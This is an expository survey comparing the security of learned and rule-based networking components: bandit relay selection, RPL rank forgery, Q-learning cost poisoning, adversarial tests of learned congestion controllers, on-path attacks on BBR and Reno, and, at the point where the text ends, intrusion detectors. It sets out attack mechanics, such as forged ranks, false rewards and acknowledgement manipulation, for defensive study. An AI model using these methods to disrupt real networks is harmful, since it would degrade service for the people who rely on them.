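Dimmer's second learned component keeps learning while in use. When there is no interference, devices take turns learning whether they need to repeat other devices' packets or can save energy by only listening. They use Exp3, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose.

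Exp3 keeps a weight w for each of its K arms. In each round it chooses arm i with probability

$$p_i = (1-\eta)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{K}$$

and, after receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of the chosen arm by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, r}{K\,p_i}\right)$$

The exploration rate η keeps Exp3 trying every arm. With two equally weighted arms and η = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies the chosen arm's weight by 1.22 and raises its probability from 50% to 54%.

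Dividing by p corrects for how rarely Exp3 tries some arms. If an arm has a 10% probability of being chosen, each reward it earns is multiplied by ten, so on average its estimated reward equals its true one. This holds for any sequence of rewards, including one chosen by an attacker. Even an attacker who knows the algorithm cannot predict its random choice, and so cannot reliably spoil only the arm that Exp3 is about to choose.

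Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire used these properties to prove a guarantee in 2002. With a suitable η, Exp3's expected total reward over T rounds falls short of the best single arm's by at most

$$2.63\sqrt{T K \ln K}$$

For two arms, this is about 310 over 10,000 rounds, or 3% of the largest possible reward. A rule that always picks the arm with the best record has no such guarantee, because an attacker can predict its choice and make that arm perform badly each time.

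The guarantee is weak over short periods. Dimmer gives each device ten rounds per turn, for which the limit is 9.8 out of a possible 10. In a five-hour test with 18 devices, each had about 250 rounds to learn, for which the limit is 49. The proof also does not cover Dimmer's practice of resetting the weight for listening after a configuration breaks the network. Poirot and Landsiedel chose Exp3 because each device's reward depends on what the others do. Their test had no attacker, and the network delivered 99.9% of packets.

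Even over long periods, Exp3 is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single arm. Suppose a jammer blocks route A for every odd packet and route B for every even one. Either route alone delivers half the packets, so Exp3 meets its guarantee if it delivers nearly half. A simple rule that sends odd packets on route B and even packets on route A would deliver them all.

The guarantee also assumes that rewards reflect actual deliveries. If a captured relay acknowledges every packet and then discards it, Exp3 receives the highest reward each time and learns to prefer that relay, so it accumulates a high total reward while delivering nothing.

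*Near Optimal Adaptive Shortest Path Routing with Stochastic Links States* (Zhou, Cheng and Wu, 2016) applied the bandit approach to whole routes. Its algorithm adjusts how much it explores each link to handle both ordinary variation and attacks. In a simulated network under jamming, the algorithm improved delay by 65.3% over existing approaches after the same learning period. Jamming changes a link's real delay, so it fits the assumptions of a bandit algorithm much better than false acknowledgements do.

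### Forged ranks and versions in RPL

In RPL, the standard routing protocol, each device broadcasts a control message that includes its rank, a number that represents its distance from the root of the network (Raoof, Matrawy and Lung, 2020, *Enhancing Routing Security in IoT*). Its neighbours use these ranks to choose a parent, the device that will relay their packets. An attacker can therefore misrepresent a path directly by broadcasting a false rank.

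In a decreased-rank attack, a captured device announces a rank that is too low. Suppose a device's current path takes 5 transmissions and it can reach the attacker in 1.2. The standard rule requires a saving of 1.5 transmissions before the device switches paths, so the attacker only has to claim that the rest of its path takes 2.3. The attacker in *Resolving the Decreased Rank Attack in RPL's IoT Networks* (2023) went much further and announced a rank of 257. By default, the root has a rank of 256 and each hop adds at least 256, so the attacker appeared to be almost at the root.

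The same control message carries a version number. Jiang and Liu (2022) explain in *Secure IoT Routing* that RPL raises this number to rebuild the whole network, and that other devices must pass it on unchanged. A captured device that raises the number can trigger an unnecessary rebuild, which uses energy and disrupts routes. This forgery is easier to prevent than a false rank because only the root should raise the version, so a signature from the root could expose any change. Each device calculates its rank from its own measurements, so a signature on a false rank would only prove who sent it.

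RPL has optional security modes that use keys to protect control messages. In more than a thousand simulations, Raoof and colleagues found that preinstalled keys kept outsiders from joining the network and used no additional resources, even during an attack. The keys did not stop wormhole attacks, in which two attackers copy messages between distant parts of the network and so need no keys. They also did not protect against insiders, who have valid keys. Optional protection against replayed messages used more energy, and the simulated devices with 8 KB of RAM kept running out of memory when it was on.

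### False costs in learned routes

A router based on Q-learning can have almost the same weakness as one based on rank. In *3R* (Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri, 2023), medical sensors regularly broadcast their best Q-value, an estimate of how good their best path is, and neighbours use these values to update their own estimates. A captured sensor can broadcast a false Q-value just as it could broadcast a false rank. Both protocols add a value for the next hop to a neighbour's estimate for the rest of the path, so a false estimate can spread through either network.

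3R limits this attack with a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether a neighbour forwards packets. It ignores broadcasts from neighbours it has observed too little, and it penalises those it does not trust. With the settings that Hajar and colleagues used and the energy term switched off, the value of a neighbour settles at

$$-(1 - \text{trust}) + 0.5 \times \text{reported value}$$

Suppose an honest neighbour has a trust score of 0.95 and reports 0.4, which gives it a value of 0.15. An attacker that reports 1, the starting value for the destination, gets a higher value with any trust score above 0.65. If it also reported 0.4, it would need a trust score above 0.95. The false report therefore lets the attacker drop some packets and still attract traffic, although the trust score prevents it from dropping them all.

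In simulations, 3R still delivered packets well when half of the 64 sensors discarded everything they received. Hajar and colleagues compared it with another learned protocol, which delivered only 75% of packets at the lowest traffic rate even without an attack. They did not test the rule-based protocol RPL, so their results do not measure the security gap between learned and rule-based routing.

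An attacker can also falsify the costs or rewards from which the router learns. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, proved what happens when Q-learning minimises costs and an attacker replaces the true cost c with a false cost c̃. They assume that the false costs are bounded and consistent, meaning that the same action in the same situation always gets the same false cost. Q-learning must also keep trying all actions while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Under these conditions, its estimates converge to the unique solution of

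$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \tilde c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')$$

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The estimates converge because each update shrinks differences between future estimates by the discount factor γ, whatever the costs are. Q-learning solves the same equation without an attack, but with the true costs instead of the false ones. Under attack, it therefore finds the best policy for the false costs, and the stable estimates give an operator no reason to suspect an attack.

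Suppose a device can send packets through relay A at a cost of 2 or relay B at a cost of 2.5, and γ is 0.9. If it faces the same choice every time, the estimates settle at 20 for A and 20.5 for B, and the device uses A. An attacker who controls B makes its cost appear to be 1.9. The estimates become 19.1 for A and 19 for B, so the device switches to B. A's cost is still 2, but its estimate falls because it includes the cost of using B later. If B acknowledges packets and then drops them, the device will keep using it.

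Huang and Zhu also showed that small lies have limited effects on the estimates:

$$\|\tilde Q - Q\| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\tilde c - c\|$$

With γ = 0.9, no estimate changes by more than ten times the largest false change in cost. But the device's choice can change abruptly when two routes have similar costs. Huang and Zhu therefore calculate a robust region, a limit on false changes within which the attacker cannot force a policy of its choice. In the example, this limit guarantees that a false change of less than 0.025 cannot make the device switch to B. The attacker actually needs a change of more than 0.25, ten times the guaranteed limit, if it can falsify both relays' costs, or more than 0.5 if it can falsify only B's.

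To force a particular policy, the attacker must make every departure from it appear to have a higher cost than following it. In some networks, an attacker who knows how actions change the network's state can do this by falsifying costs in only some states, whatever the true costs are.

These results apply only partly to working networks, where all the devices learn at once and conditions change. 3R also uses a fixed learning rate of 0.5, so the convergence proof does not cover it. The fixed rate does help 3R recover from a false estimate, since five honest updates remove about 97% of the old estimate's weight. With a shrinking learning rate, Q-learning may need hundreds of honest updates to correct the effect of hundreds of false ones. A node running RPL can correct a false rank as soon as it receives an honest one.

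The learned radio controller in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) limits extreme rewards and filters out statistically unusual ones, which helped it maintain its performance under reward poisoning. By Huang and Zhu's bound, limiting the size of false rewards also limits their effect on Q-learning estimates. But this simple defence would not stop relay B, because a cost of 1.9 is not unusual in a network where honest relays have a cost of 2.

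False rewards can also come from devices that rate other devices. In *iTRPL*, Dey and Ghosh (2024) propose a version of RPL in which parents rate their children's behaviour and the root learns from the combined ratings whether to reorganise the network. They assume that nobody can compromise the root, but a captured parent could still give an honest child a bad rating.

### The same attack on learned and standard routing

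Counassegarane and Punniakodi (2026), in *Enhancing IoT Routing Security*, simulated a blackhole attack on standard RPL and a learned version in networks of 20 to 80 devices. In this attack, a captured device advertises a very good path and then drops every packet it attracts. The attack cut standard RPL's delivery rate from 95% to 40%.

The learned version has three parts. First, each device keeps a probability for every neighbour, raising it when the neighbour forwards a packet and lowering it when forwarding fails. Second, a search procedure scores possible routes on energy, delay, length and trust. Third, a trust module excludes neighbours that drop too many packets.

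Counassegarane and Punniakodi's main text and their table of components give different results for the same designs under attack:

| Design | Delivery, main text | Delivery, component table | Energy, main text | Energy, component table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RPL | 40% | 40% | 0.41 J | 0.41 J |
| Learned version without trust module | 63% | 59% | 0.33 J | 0.65 J |
| Learned version with trust module | 82% | 94% | 0.28 J | 0.60 J |

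In both sets of results, the learned version is much more secure, at least as measured by delivery. Whether it saves energy is unclear, because the version with the trust module used 32% less energy than standard RPL according to the text, but 46% more according to the table.

Learning accounts for only part of the gain in delivery. The component that learns probabilities delivered 55–58% of packets on its own, 15 to 18 percentage points more than standard RPL. The trust module added another 19 points according to the text, or 35 according to the table. It compares a score with a threshold that engineers chose. Engineers could add a similar module to standard RPL, but Counassegarane and Punniakodi did not test that combination under the same attack, so only the learned version in their comparison has this defence.

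The attacker also did not adapt to the learned version. Advertising a false rank works well against standard RPL, which uses ranks to choose a parent, but dropping every packet works poorly against a design that monitors whether neighbours forward packets, because it gives the clearest evidence of an attack. An adapted attacker might forge the feedback or forward just enough packets to remain trusted.

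Jiang and Liu designed an attacker of the second kind. It drops only data packets and forwards all control messages, so RPL does not start a repair. It monitors its neighbours and keeps its forwarding rate slightly above their average. In a variation, it drops the packets of one chosen child so that the root suspects the child instead. These methods evaded several existing defences. Jiang and Liu also developed a trust-based defence that detected them with high accuracy but used 3.4% more energy.

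An attacker who hides by forwarding packets about as often as honest devices do can cause only limited damage. If honest devices forward 90% of packets, an attacker who stays just above that rate can drop slightly less than one packet in ten, while a blackhole attacker drops them all. A trust module can therefore be useful even when it fails to identify the attacker. But the limit on dropped packets depends on an accurate count of forwarded packets, and an attacker who can forge acknowledgements could drop far more.

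## Learned and hand-written congestion control under the same bad conditions

A packet that the gateway forwards to the internet shares links with traffic from many other senders. If together they send faster than a link can carry, packets wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the link drops some of them. Congestion control sets how fast each sender transmits, so that the senders use the available capacity without filling the queues. Engineers have written rules to do this for decades, and more recently researchers have trained neural networks to do it.

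Two studies from 2026 tested learned controllers under deliberately bad conditions, and their results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found learned controllers more robust than hand-written ones, but Hè and colleagues found conditions in which a learned controller had 94% less throughput than a hand-written one.

Both studies concern general internet transport, so they apply more directly to gateways and cloud links than to tiny sensors. A temperature reading fits in one packet, so a sensor that sends only such readings has almost no use for congestion control. A gateway that uploads camera footage or downloads firmware for hundreds of devices needs a congestion controller, and its link may resemble the 1 to 96 Mbps links in Chen and colleagues' tests.

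### How a sender chooses its rate

Most senders keep a congestion window, a limit on how many packets can await acknowledgement at once. The ideal window is the link's capacity multiplied by the round-trip time. At 48 Mbps and 20 milliseconds, this is 960,000 bits, or 80 packets of 1,500 bytes. A smaller window leaves the link idle part of the time, and a larger one makes the extra packets wait in the queue. The sender isn't told the link's capacity, so it has to estimate the right window from the acknowledgements it receives.

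Hand-written controllers decide how fast to send in different ways. Reno adds about one packet to its window per round trip and halves the window when a packet is lost. Cubic also responds to losses but increases its window along a different curve. Vegas calculates the throughput it would get at the lowest measured round-trip time, and slows down if its actual throughput is much lower, which suggests a queue. Google's BBR estimates capacity from the highest delivery rate in the last 10 round trips, and the delay of an empty path from the lowest round-trip time in the last 10 seconds. It normally sends at the estimated capacity. At regular intervals it sends 25% faster to test for spare capacity, then 25% slower to drain any queue this created.

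*Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora, an early learned controller. After training in simple simulated networks, Aurora matched or outperformed recent hand-written controllers in preliminary tests, but its designers left fairness, safety and performance in unfamiliar networks as open problems. Orca combines learning with TCP, the internet's main transport protocol. A neural network periodically adjusts the congestion window, and between these adjustments ordinary TCP rules update it with each acknowledgement. Canopy builds on this approach and adds formal verification to the training. Sage learned its policy from recordings of many hand-written controllers, and uses 69 measurements to choose an action every 10 milliseconds.

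### False measurements of the minimum delay

In Chen and colleagues' first test, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning changes the minimum round-trip time before the controller reads it. Orca, Canopy, BBR and Vegas all use this number. The adversary can change it by up to 5% in one version and up to 50% in the other.

At first, the adversary's reward was simply the negative of the reward used to train Orca and Canopy. This made the results hard to compare. The adversary lengthened the queues of Orca and Canopy but lowered the utilisation (the share of available capacity used) of BBR and Vegas, which also shortened their queues. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

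$$R = -U - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[d < \tau]$$

Here U is utilisation and d is the recent queuing delay. The last factor is 1 when d is below τ, the controller's average queuing delay without an attack, and 0 otherwise. The penalty α discourages the adversary from lowering utilisation just by making the sender more cautious, which would also shorten the queue.

The adversary trained on four recordings of changing bandwidth, called traces, and Chen and colleagues tested it on 14 others. With changes of up to 50%, the results were:

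| Controller | Utilisation without attack | Utilisation under attack | Drop in points | Drop as a percentage | Queuing delay, before and during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% | 91.7% | 2.6 | 2.8% | 19.2 ms, 22.2 ms |
| Orca (learned) | 81.4% | 73.7% | 7.7 | 9.5% | 4.3 ms, 4.2 ms |
| Vegas (hand-written) | 70.9% | 60.3% | 10.6 | 15.0% | 2.9 ms, 2.7 ms |
| BBR (hand-written) | 81.5% | 66.8% | 14.7 | 18.0% | 6.0 ms, 6.3 ms |

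The hand-written controllers lost more by either measure. Vegas's queue became slightly shorter, so part of its loss may reflect more cautious sending. Canopy had by far the longest queue even without an attack. A long queue keeps the link busy while a controller makes mistakes, which may be one reason Canopy lost so little.

False minimum delays probably do so much harm because BBR and Vegas both use the minimum round-trip time in their formulas. BBR limits its window to twice the estimated capacity multiplied by this minimum. If the adversary halves the minimum, the limit falls to just enough data to fill the link, with no allowance for late acknowledgements. In Vegas, halving the minimum doubles the expected throughput, so an empty path seems to have a long queue.

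With changes of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than one percentage point of utilisation, dropping by 4.5. Orca lost 0.9 points, and Vegas and Canopy lost about 0.1 each, so Vegas was more robust than Orca to small errors.

On traces recorded in real cellular networks, larger changes again reduced link utilization less for the learned controllers (1.1 percentage points for Canopy and 4.3 for Orca) than for BBR (7.0) and Vegas (11.5). But BBR still used more of the link under attack than Orca did (83.1% compared with 78.9%), because it started from 90.1% and Orca from 83.2%. Their queuing delays under attack were nearly the same.

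Chen and colleagues also tried random errors, presumably within the wider limits. On the simulated traces, BBR lost 8.9 points to random errors, more than half of what it lost to the adversary. BBR's weakness may therefore be as much a reliability problem as a security problem. Vegas lost only 0.9 points to random errors, so most of its loss under attack came from how the adversary chose the errors.

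### Hostile changes in bandwidth

In the second test, the adversary leaves the measurements alone and sets the link's bandwidth at each step, between 1 and 96 Mbps. When it had complete freedom, it switched abruptly between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change between successive steps over a sliding window of k steps:

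$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t} |b_i - b_{i-1}| \le 48 \text{ Mbps}$$

Here b_i is the bandwidth at step i. This limit is quite loose, because the average change would be only about 32 Mbps even if every bandwidth were an independent random number between 1 and 96 Mbps.

Chen and colleagues trained an adversary against each of six controllers and kept the most damaging trace each adversary produced. They then ran all six controllers on all six traces and compared the results with averages over ten random traces that obeyed the same limits. TCP Illinois, one of the hand-written controllers, responds to both loss and delay. Another, TCP LP, is for low-priority background transfers and slows down as soon as delay suggests congestion.

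| Controller | Utilisation, random traces | Utilisation, worst of six traces | Drop in points | Drop as a percentage | Queuing delay, random and worst | Drop on the trace made for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 | 7.8% | 17.1 ms, 17.8 ms | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 | 12.7% | 12.7 ms, 22.4 ms | 10.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 | 25.7% | 2.2 ms, 7.5 ms | 16.7 |
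| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 | 18.7% | 15.4 ms, 15.7 ms | 15.1 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 | 19.9% | 12.3 ms, 15.4 ms | 7.7 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 | 34.6% | 6.8 ms, 10.4 ms | 10.2 |

On their worst traces, the learned controllers lost 7 and 12 points, and the hand-written ones lost 17 to 30. Vegas lost the fewest points of the hand-written controllers but the second-largest percentage, because it used little of the link to begin with.

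The last column is less clear. Cubic lost 7.7 points and Orca 10.1 on the traces made for them. Cubic's 18.8-point loss came from the trace made for Vegas, so the adversary that trained against Cubic missed a far more damaging trace. The adversaries that trained against Orca and Canopy may have missed worse traces too. The table therefore shows only the worst drops that Chen and colleagues found, and further searching could change the ranking.

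Three of the four hand-written controllers did better than both learned ones on the trace made for Orca. Cubic used 95.4% of the link with a queuing delay of 51 milliseconds, while Orca used 85.5% with a delay of 62 milliseconds and Canopy used 87.7% with a delay of 69 milliseconds. An operator whose link behaved like that trace would be better off with Cubic, even though Cubic had the larger drop across the six traces.

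The learned controllers also kept longer queues. Canopy had the longest average queuing delay on all six traces. On the trace made for Cubic, delays were 72 and 79 milliseconds for the learned controllers and between 17 and 46 for the hand-written ones. In the refrigerated warehouse, a command to the compressor might wait in the same queue as a large upload. An extra 79 milliseconds would not matter there, but it could matter to someone operating a machine remotely.

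### Faster adjustments and adversarial training

On the trace made for Canopy, the average changes in Orca's and Canopy's windows were roughly 7 to 45 times as large as those of the hand-written controllers. This contradicted Chen and colleagues' first explanation for why learned controllers were more robust, which was that they adjust the window more smoothly. They suggest instead that learned controllers respond faster. In their example, Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's followed it only loosely. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by slowing Orca's adjustments and measuring the effect.

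TCP LP can lose throughput by responding too slowly to changes in bandwidth. In the trace made for it, bandwidth repeatedly climbs to a peak and then falls. LP doesn't slow down enough after each peak, so its queue grows a little with every cycle. After several cycles, the average delay passes LP's threshold and LP cuts its window sharply, even if bandwidth is rising again. It then adds back about one packet per round trip, and the next build-up of delay interrupts its recovery. On this trace, Orca used 93% of the link and LP used 75%. However, LP cannot distinguish a hostile trace from competing traffic, and it is designed to leave capacity for other traffic, so some of this loss is intended.

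Chen and colleagues improved Orca further by continuing its training with hostile traces selected 20% of the time. On the trace made for the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and queuing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Cubic still did better on that trace. Chen and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the retrained Orca, and a new adversary might have found other weaknesses.

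Retraining also worsened Orca's performance in some ways. On ordinary simulated traces, its queuing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. On random traces, its utilisation fell from 95.6% to 94.7% in one of Chen and colleagues' tables and to 90.8% in another. Results also varied widely and irregularly with the share of hostile traces used in retraining. With 10%, utilisation on the hostile trace fell to 80.1%, below that of the original Orca. With 80%, it was 90.4% on the hostile trace but only 33.7% on random ones.

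### A search for avoidable failures

REGUARD, a tool by Hè and colleagues, searches for conditions with high regret, meaning that the learned controller does much worse than the best available alternative. For Sage, the alternative is whichever of BBR, Cubic and NewReno (a version of Reno) scores highest. Each controller runs in its own copy of an emulated network, and bandwidth, loss and delay change at the same moments in every copy. A reinforcement learning agent runs the search, and its reward increases as Sage falls further behind.

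For each control interval, a controller's score is

$$0.60\,\frac{\text{delivery rate}}{\text{capacity}} + 0.25\,\frac{\text{base round-trip time}}{\text{current round-trip time}} - 0.15\,\text{loss}$$

with each quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Throughput therefore counts more than twice as much as delay.

Hè and colleagues proved how close the search comes to the worst case under certain assumptions. If ẽ is the scenario it returns and R is regret, then

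$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta$$

Here, ε is how far the search falls short of the best possible search, and δ is how far the best hand-written controller falls short of the best reference policy in the worst scenario. The theorem doesn't give values for ε and δ, so it cannot rule out much worse scenarios.

REGUARD found scenarios in which Sage's score was on average 63.8% below that of the best hand-written controller, compared with 1.7% under normal conditions. In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. BBR kept sending at close to the link's capacity, while Sage treated each loss as a sign of congestion and slowed down sharply.

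In another example, the link's bandwidth dropped suddenly from 150 to 5 Mbps. Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to return to half its earlier size. BBR also cut its window, but it returned to half its earlier size within 50 milliseconds and was at 1,342 packets after 100 milliseconds. That many packets would take about three seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link, so a recovery this fast is only useful if the bandwidth soon returns. In this trace it did return. After the longest period at 5 Mbps, BBR's window exceeded 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

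Such failures may not require a very clever attacker. Random search found an average gap of 40.7% for Sage, almost two thirds of REGUARD's result. This suggests that Sage is generally unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

Hè and colleagues also tested two learned controllers outside congestion control: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. They report losses of 43–64% across all three controllers, but their detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park. Park's 43.5% is a gap in completion time. In one example, it sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers, while a simple rule sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast ones. Pensieve kept requesting high-quality video after bandwidth had collapsed. Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale and is measured against a calculation that uses the bandwidth of upcoming video segments, which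 no real controller, learned or hand-written, has in advance.

### Guard rules from the failures

REGUARD also uses the scenarios it finds to protect the controller. It compares what the learned controller did at each step with what the best alternative did, and labels the states in which the controller should have sent more or less. A program then searches for simple rules that predict these labels. Each rule compares a few of the controller's measurements with their usual range under normal conditions. One rule for Sage has this form:

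- losses have just increased to a level in the highest 5%,
- the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter, and
- the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth,
- so send faster.

The low round-trip time indicates that the queue is short, so congestion is less likely to have caused the losses. When a rule applies, REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's chosen action by a fixed step, within set limits. Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged. The rules are therefore easy to read, although a program derived them from data.

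The first round of rules closed 80.0% of the gap for Sage, 85.0% for Pensieve and 79.1% for Park on test scenarios that REGUARD had not used to derive the rules. Hè and colleagues then ran a harder test, searching for new failures in the protected version of Sage. The average gap was 15.3% after one round of rules and 3.8% after three. The first-round rules also reduced Sage's small gap under normal conditions by a third.

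Retraining worked much worse for Sage. It only partly fixed the example with packet loss, and some retrained versions increased the gap under normal conditions about fifteenfold. Chen and colleagues' retraining of Orca did far less harm at its best setting, but Orca also did very badly on random traces when it trained mostly on hostile ones. Guard rules avoid this risk because they don't change the neural network's weights.

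The rules still depend on the hand-written controllers, since REGUARD derives every correction from a case in which one of them did better. If BBR, Cubic and NewReno all fail in some condition, REGUARD has no better behaviour to copy. Sage and the rules must also finish each decision within 10 milliseconds. On a server, Sage alone took 4.1 milliseconds and the rules raised this to about 5, so a gateway with a processor less than half as fast might miss the deadline.

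### Why the two results are compatible

Chen and colleagues measured each controller's drop from its own baseline, while Hè and colleagues measured regret. A controller with a small drop can still have high regret. For example, Orca's worst drop was smaller than Cubic's, but Orca was 10 points behind Cubic on the trace made for Orca.

The best-of-three comparison is also demanding, because an operator has to choose one controller in advance, while REGUARD can compare Sage with BBR in one scenario and with Cubic in another. When losses have nothing to do with congestion, Cubic and NewReno may slow down almost as much as Sage, because they also treat loss as a sign of congestion. BBR did far better than Sage in the packet-loss example, but this is weak evidence that hand-written controllers in general would.

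The studies also tested different designs. Orca's network works on top of TCP's ordinary rules, which may limit its mistakes, and Canopy's training was meant to make it robust. Sage has neither safeguard. Chen and colleagues' second test changed only bandwidth, while REGUARD could also change packet loss and delay, so Orca and Canopy were never tested under the condition that produced Sage's 94% loss.

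Most importantly, REGUARD did not run the same search against each hand-written controller. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, ran a similar search against the controllers in Linux. Their tool varies bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and delay between 5 and 100 milliseconds, keeps the most damaging traces and alters them further. In the worst conditions it found, the hand-written controllers fell short of the available throughput by these amounts:

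| Controller | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Vegas | 85% |
| BBR | 79% |
| Cubic | 46% |
| Reno | 41% |

Part of each shortfall is unavoidable because no sender can use new capacity before detecting it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also compared 17 hand-written controllers in pairs, searching for conditions in which one did much worse than the other. Every controller had at least one substantial weakness. When they compared throughput alone, they found conditions for each of the other 16 controllers in which BBR achieved over 80% less. BBR can therefore fall almost as far behind another hand-written controller as Sage fell behind BBR.

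Some of BBR's losses came from a bug in Linux. The search kept delay high for about a second and then cut it suddenly so newer packets overtook older ones. BBR resent a packet that was only late, and the receiver then failed to update its acknowledgements, which left BBR waiting for a timeout. The bug did not reappear in a newer version of Linux, but the search still found conditions in which BBR was much slower than Cubic and Vegas.

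BBR's own rules can also cause it to stall. *CC-Fuzz* (2022) describes a case in which unnecessary retransmissions disrupt the timing of BBR's capacity measurements and make them too low. Once the correct measurements expire, BBR slows down. The next measurements are lower still, and the connection can stall indefinitely.

These percentages cannot be compared directly with Sage's 63.8%, because that score combines throughput, delay and loss. But they show that which controller has the advantage depends heavily on the target of the search. BBR has the advantage when the search targets Sage, but loses it to its competitors when it is the target itself. Measuring the security gap would require running the same search against each of Sage, Orca, BBR and Cubic, with the same score and the same set of alternatives.

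### What an attacker on the path could do

Neither study assumes a realistic attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing a controller's measurements directly would require access to the sender's internal processing. They treat hostile bandwidth as something that could occur naturally. Hè and colleagues look for network conditions without asking who could cause them.

An attacker could create some of these conditions from a compromised router, or by impersonating the gateway on a local network. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach et al., 2019) defines such an on-path attacker as one who can record, change, drop, delay and inject traffic on a link but cannot break encryption. This attacker can reproduce a hostile bandwidth trace by holding packets back, but only below the link's real capacity. Raising the minimum round-trip time is harder, because a single packet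 that gets through without delay restores the true value. To lower the minimum, the attacker has to acknowledge data before it arrives, which is possible with TCP because TCP neither encrypts nor authenticates its headers.

In 2020, Peterson, Jero and colleagues tested this kind of attacker against BBR in *aBBRate*. They generated 30,297 attack strategies that manipulated acknowledgements. Of these, 4,820 stalled the connection, 4,025 slowed it down and 14 made it send too fast. All 8,859 successful strategies needed an attacker on the path. Early acknowledgements halved the measured round-trip time in one example, and also hid losses from BBR. Each time BBR tested for spare capacity, the false acknowledgements made the higher rate appear sustainable, so its sending rate grew from 6 to 800 Mbps in under two seconds on a 100 Mbps link.

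The attacker can also slow BBR just by delaying acknowledgements. The delays create pauses that lower BBR's capacity measurements, and BBR slows further as older measurements expire. With one competing connection, this attack cut BBR's average throughput from 51.7 to 3.6 Mbps. NewReno also slowed when acknowledgements arrived late, but its rate then stayed constant. But BBR resisted three older attacks that work against NewReno, such as splitting one acknowledgement into several. Peterson and colleagues note that the delay attack should also work against QUIC, a newer transport protocol with encrypted headers, because the attacker doesn't need to read or change anything.

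Some attacks don't require the attacker to be on the path between sender and receiver. According to *Fairness of Congestion-Based Congestion Control* (2017), BBR gives a larger share of a link to connections with longer round-trip times. A receiver can therefore take bandwidth from others by delaying its own incoming traffic, and the sender would find this very hard to detect.

Reno is vulnerable to a different attack, which we can calculate from its rule. If the attacker drops one packet in every N, the window rises from W/2 to W, one packet per round trip, and then halves again. Each cycle lasts W/2 round trips with an average window of 3W/4, so

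$$N = \frac{W}{2}\cdot\frac{3W}{4} = \frac{3W^2}{8}$$

For N = 1,000, W is about 52 packets and the average window is about 39. With a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds and packets of 1,500 bytes, Reno sends at about 23 Mbps, however fast the link is. The attacker can therefore keep a 96 Mbps link three-quarters empty by dropping only about two packets per second. BBR would hardly respond to so few losses.

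Meier and colleagues describe an attack on PCC, a congestion controller that learns by trial and error without a neural network. PCC repeatedly tries slightly higher and lower sending rates and moves towards whichever works better. An on-path attacker can drop packets during both trials so that neither rate seems better. PCC then tries larger differences, up to 5%, and its rate keeps varying by that much. This variation is minor for one connection, but the attacker could make many connections to the same destination vary together. Meier and colleagues give no measurements for this attack. They suggest that PCC could check whether losses coincide with its trials and limit the size of its rate changes.

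The tests of Sage suggest a stronger attack. Sage took 9.15 seconds to regain half its window after one sudden drop in bandwidth, so an attacker who briefly throttled the link every nine seconds might keep the window below that level permanently. BBR would recover between the interruptions, unless the attacker delayed its acknowledgements instead.

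## Learned intrusion detectors and signature rules

The gateway that sends the warehouse's traffic to the internet is a good place to check it for attacks. Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* that IoT devices seldom have the processing power to run their own detector, so networks often place one at the edge. There it might detect that a captured sensor has started probing other devices or has joined a flood against a distant server.

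An intrusion detector can use a trained model, a list of signatures or both. Most studies attack only one of these designs, so the evidence on how their security compares is largely indirect.

### From packets to a verdict

Many learned detectors group packets into flows, where a flow is the set of packets that two programs exchange over one connection. Software called a flow exporter reduces each flow to a short list of features. Suppose a sensor and a server exchange 12 packets in 3 seconds, and the sensor sends 8 of them. The exporter records a duration of 3 seconds, 8 packets sent, 4 received and a rate of 4 packets per second, along with byte counts, the protocol and the port numbers. The detector then rescales the numbers to a common range, encodes categories such as the protocol as numbers, and passes everything to a model, which outputs a class or a score. Encrypting the packets'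 contents removes little of the model's input, because the model receives only these features and not the packets.

A signature detector such as Suricata, a widely used open-source program, puts the packets of a connection back in order, checks their headers against written conditions and searches their contents for a pattern. A signature might require a connection to a camera's login port that contains a default password used by a known botnet (a group of captured devices under one attacker's control). If every condition holds, the detector raises an alert that names the signature, and an analyst can read the signature to see what triggered it. But encryption hides the contents from this search, and someone has to study an attack before they can write a signature for it.

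### Evasion with three features

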